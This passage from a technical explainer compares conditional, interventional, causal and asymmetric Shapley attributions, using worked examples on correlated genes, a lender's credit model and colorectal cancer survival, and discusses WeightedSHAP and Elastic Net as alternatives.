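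When two genes are strongly correlated, the Lasso may keep the wrong one. The coefficients (2, 0) and (1, 1), for example, have the same sum and therefore the same Lasso penalty, so chance variation in the sample can decide between them. If the Lasso drops the true gene, that gene's interventional attribution is zero, while conditional attribution still gives it a share.

Changing how the model is fitted can also solve the problem. Elastic Net, a common alternative to the Lasso, adds a penalty on the squared coefficients. The squares sum to 4 for (2, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so this penalty favours spreading the weight over both genes. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Elastic Net and found that its interventional attributions recovered more true genes than those of the Lasso. They judged this about as effective as using conditional attributions with the Lasso, and it took seconds,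 whereas estimating the conditional matrices had taken hours. In this experiment, then, conditional attributions helped mostly by compensating for the sparsity of the Lasso model.

The evidence has other limits. It comes from one dataset, with results shown as curves. The simulated response was a sum with equal weights, which suits a linear model. The ranking averages over patients, so it doesn't test explanations for a single patient.

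Conditional attributions can also make the ranking worse when the fitted model is right. Suppose two uncorrelated genes each have a coefficient of 1, and a third gene has no effect on the response but has a correlation of 0.7 with each of them. Even if the model recovers the true formula exactly, the root-mean-square attributions are:

| | Gene 1 (causal) | Gene 2 (causal) | Gene 3 (no effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
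| Interventional | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The third gene comes first in the conditional ranking because it is closely correlated with the sum of the other two. On its own it explains 1.96 of the response's variance of 2, while each causal gene explains 1. A laboratory that tested genes in this order would start with a gene that has no effect on the response. The same gene would be a good choice, however, for a diagnostic test that can measure only one gene.

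The scientist's choice depends on how reliable the fitted coefficients are. When features are strongly correlated and cases are few, the coefficients are unstable, and spreading credit across correlated features gives some protection if the model has dropped the right one. Spreading the credit only obscures what the model has learned if there is enough data to estimate the coefficients well.

### Ranking features by how well they recover the prediction

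A reader may want a short list of features that is enough to estimate the model's prediction. Kwon and Zou tested conditional Shapley values for this purpose. They reveal a case's features one at a time, starting with the largest absolute attribution, and after each step they take the absolute difference between the actual output and the expected output given the revealed features. The score is the sum of these differences, and lower is better.

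With two features, only the first one revealed matters, and a little algebra shows when the Shapley value picks the wrong one. Measure everything from the mean output. Let v1 and v2 be the expected outputs when only feature 1 or only feature 2 is known, and let f be the actual output. The Shapley formula gives

φ1 + φ2 = f

φ1 − φ2 = v1 − v2

Feature 1 therefore has the larger absolute attribution when f × (v1 − v2) is positive. It gives the better prediction when |f − v1| is smaller than |f − v2|, that is, when (2f − v1 − v2) × (v1 − v2) is positive. Unless v1 = v2, the two rankings conflict exactly when f and 2f − v1 − v2 have opposite signs, which means that the average of the two one-feature predictions is on the same side of the mean as the actual output but farther from it. The rankings conflict for the earlier applicant with average income and savings of 1, because that average is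 1.1 points above the mean and the actual output is 1 point above it.

For correlated Gaussian features, f and 2f − v1 − v2 are Gaussian too. Two such quantities with mean zero and correlation r have opposite signs in a fraction arccos(r)/π of cases, and here

r = s√(1 − ρ²) / √(s² − 4ρ²β1²β2²), with s = β1² + β2²

Kwon and Zou plotted the regions where the ranking fails for two models at two correlations. The formula gives the share of cases that fall in those regions:

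| Model | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x1 + x2 | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| 0.5x1 + x2 | 3.9% | 13.5% |

These failures aren't a reason to prefer interventional attributions, though. The lender's coefficients of 2 and 1 are in the same proportion as the second model's, so at ρ = 0.6 the conditional ranking also picks the less informative feature for 13.5% of the lender's applicants. The interventional ranking does so for 27%. For example, an applicant with income of 1 and savings of 1.5 has interventional attributions of 2 and 1.5, which rank income first. But knowing only the applicant's income leaves an error of 0.9 points in the predicted score, while knowing only the savings leaves an error of 0.2.

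Kwon and Zou ranked 100 equally correlated features by Shapley value and by two simpler measures, what each feature adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins last. Ranking by last contribution did best on 100 random cases. At ρ = 0.6, its average score was 1.49 (standard error 0.06), against 1.65 (standard error 0.08) for the Shapley value, where lower is better. However, the last contributions were harder to estimate.

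Their proposed method, WeightedSHAP, averages a feature's contributions with unequal weights for different coalition sizes, and chooses the weights that minimise the score. It reached a score of 0.77. The Shapley value is one of the options it chooses from, so it can't do worse than the Shapley value on that score, and the comparison again favours WeightedSHAP by construction. The improvement is large, but the weighted attributions no longer have to add up to the output's difference from its mean. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of a good attribution and that different users may want different ones.

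For a linear Gaussian model, you don't need attributions to find the set of features of a given size with the smallest prediction error. The conditional mean gives the error for any set directly, so you can search over sets of that size.

### What causal knowledge adds

Neither version accounts for which features influence which. An applicant who asks what would happen if their income actually changed needs to know whether income affects savings.

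Heskes and colleagues put this knowledge into the value function. Their v(S) is the expected output if someone sets the features in S to their actual values in the world and the remaining features respond. Suppose income influences savings and nothing else links the two. Setting income then moves expected savings to ρz1, but setting savings leaves expected income at its mean. Measured from the mean output, the values are

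v({1}) = β1z1 + ρβ2z1

v({2}) = β2z2

v({1,2}) = β1z1 + β2z2

Income adds β1z1 + ρβ2z1 if it joins first and β1z1 if it joins second. Savings add β2z2 if they join first and β2z2 − ρβ2z1 if they join second. The averages are

φ1 = β1z1 + (ρ/2)β2z1

φ2 = β2z2 − (ρ/2)β2z1

In case A, the causal attributions are 2.3 for income and 0.7 for savings. Only one of the two transfers in the conditional version remains, the 0.3 points from savings to income, because savings don't influence income here.

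Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed in 2019, use causal knowledge differently. They keep the conditional value function but drop every order in which an effect comes before its cause. If income influences savings, only the order with income first is left, and the attributions are

φ1 = (β1 + ρβ2)z1

φ2 = β2(z2 − ρz1)

In case A, these are 2.6 and 0.4. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* derives the same formulas for a gene that influences a disease state. It points out that the gene's attribution equals the total effect in a standard mediation analysis, which is the direct effect plus the effect through the disease state.

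The table shows the attributions of income and savings in case A under the four causal structures that Heskes and colleagues consider. In all four, the interventional attributions are (2, 1) and the conditional attributions are (1.7, 1.3).

| Causal structure | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Income influences savings | 2.3; 0.7 | 2.6; 0.4 |
| Savings influence income | 1.4; 1.6 | 0.8; 2.2 |
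| A third factor influences both | 2; 1 | 1.7; 1.3 |
| Each influences the other | 1.7; 1.3 | 1.7; 1.3 |

When a third factor (a confounder) causes the whole correlation between two features, setting one feature doesn't change the other, so the causal attributions equal the interventional ones. The smartphone data may be close to this case, since Janzing and colleagues describe the person's activity as a common cause of the measurements. When each feature influences the other, the causal attributions equal the conditional ones. The asymmetric values can't distinguish confounding from mutual influence, because neither gives a reason to exclude any ordering of the features. Heskes and colleagues consider this a weakness of the asymmetric values.

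They also object that asymmetric values can jump when one assumes a causal link of zero strength. Their example is a model that outputs 1 when two independent yes/no features differ and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each feature normally gets ¼. Assuming that the first feature comes before the second changes the attributions to 0 and ½, even though the first has no effect on the second. This can't happen in a linear model with independent features, because each feature adds the same amount in every order, so dropping some orders doesn't change the attributions.

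Where the order is clear, the choice between causal and asymmetric values depends partly on how people assign credit. Heskes and colleagues cite two theories. In one, people imagine several possible orders of events, which fits the causal version. In the other, people mainly credit the root cause in a sequence of events, which fits the asymmetric version.

In case A, if income influences savings, a fall in the applicant's income to the average would lower the score by 2.6 points, as calculated earlier, while a fall in savings alone to the average would lower it by 1 point. These effects add up to 3.6 because both include the 0.6 points that income contributes through savings. The attributions must sum to 3, so each version misstates at least one effect. The asymmetric version is correct for income but too low for savings, the interventional version is correct for savings but too low for income,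 and the causal version is too low for both. A lender who wants to advise applicants would do better to give them the two effects than an attribution.

Causal assumptions can change conclusions about a population as well. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* used a random forest to predict survival without relapse in 845 patients with colorectal cancer. The model's C-index, an accuracy measure that is 0.5 for random guesses, was 0.754. Leaving out the genetic data lowered it only to 0.731, which makes the genes look unimportant. Conditional Shapley values, which split the 0.254 above chance among the features, gave the genes 0.130 and the tumour stage 0.091. For the same patients and model, assuming that genes influence the stage and not the reverse raised the genes' share to 0.173 and lowered the stage's to 0.062.

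That direction has to come from medical knowledge. The paper uses asymmetric values rather than causal ones because causal values require more of this knowledge. To compute them, an analyst would have to say whether the genes' correlations with features such as age and tumour site come from mutual influence or from a hidden common cause, which doctors often don't know. But the asymmetric values, too, have no causal interpretation without further assumptions.
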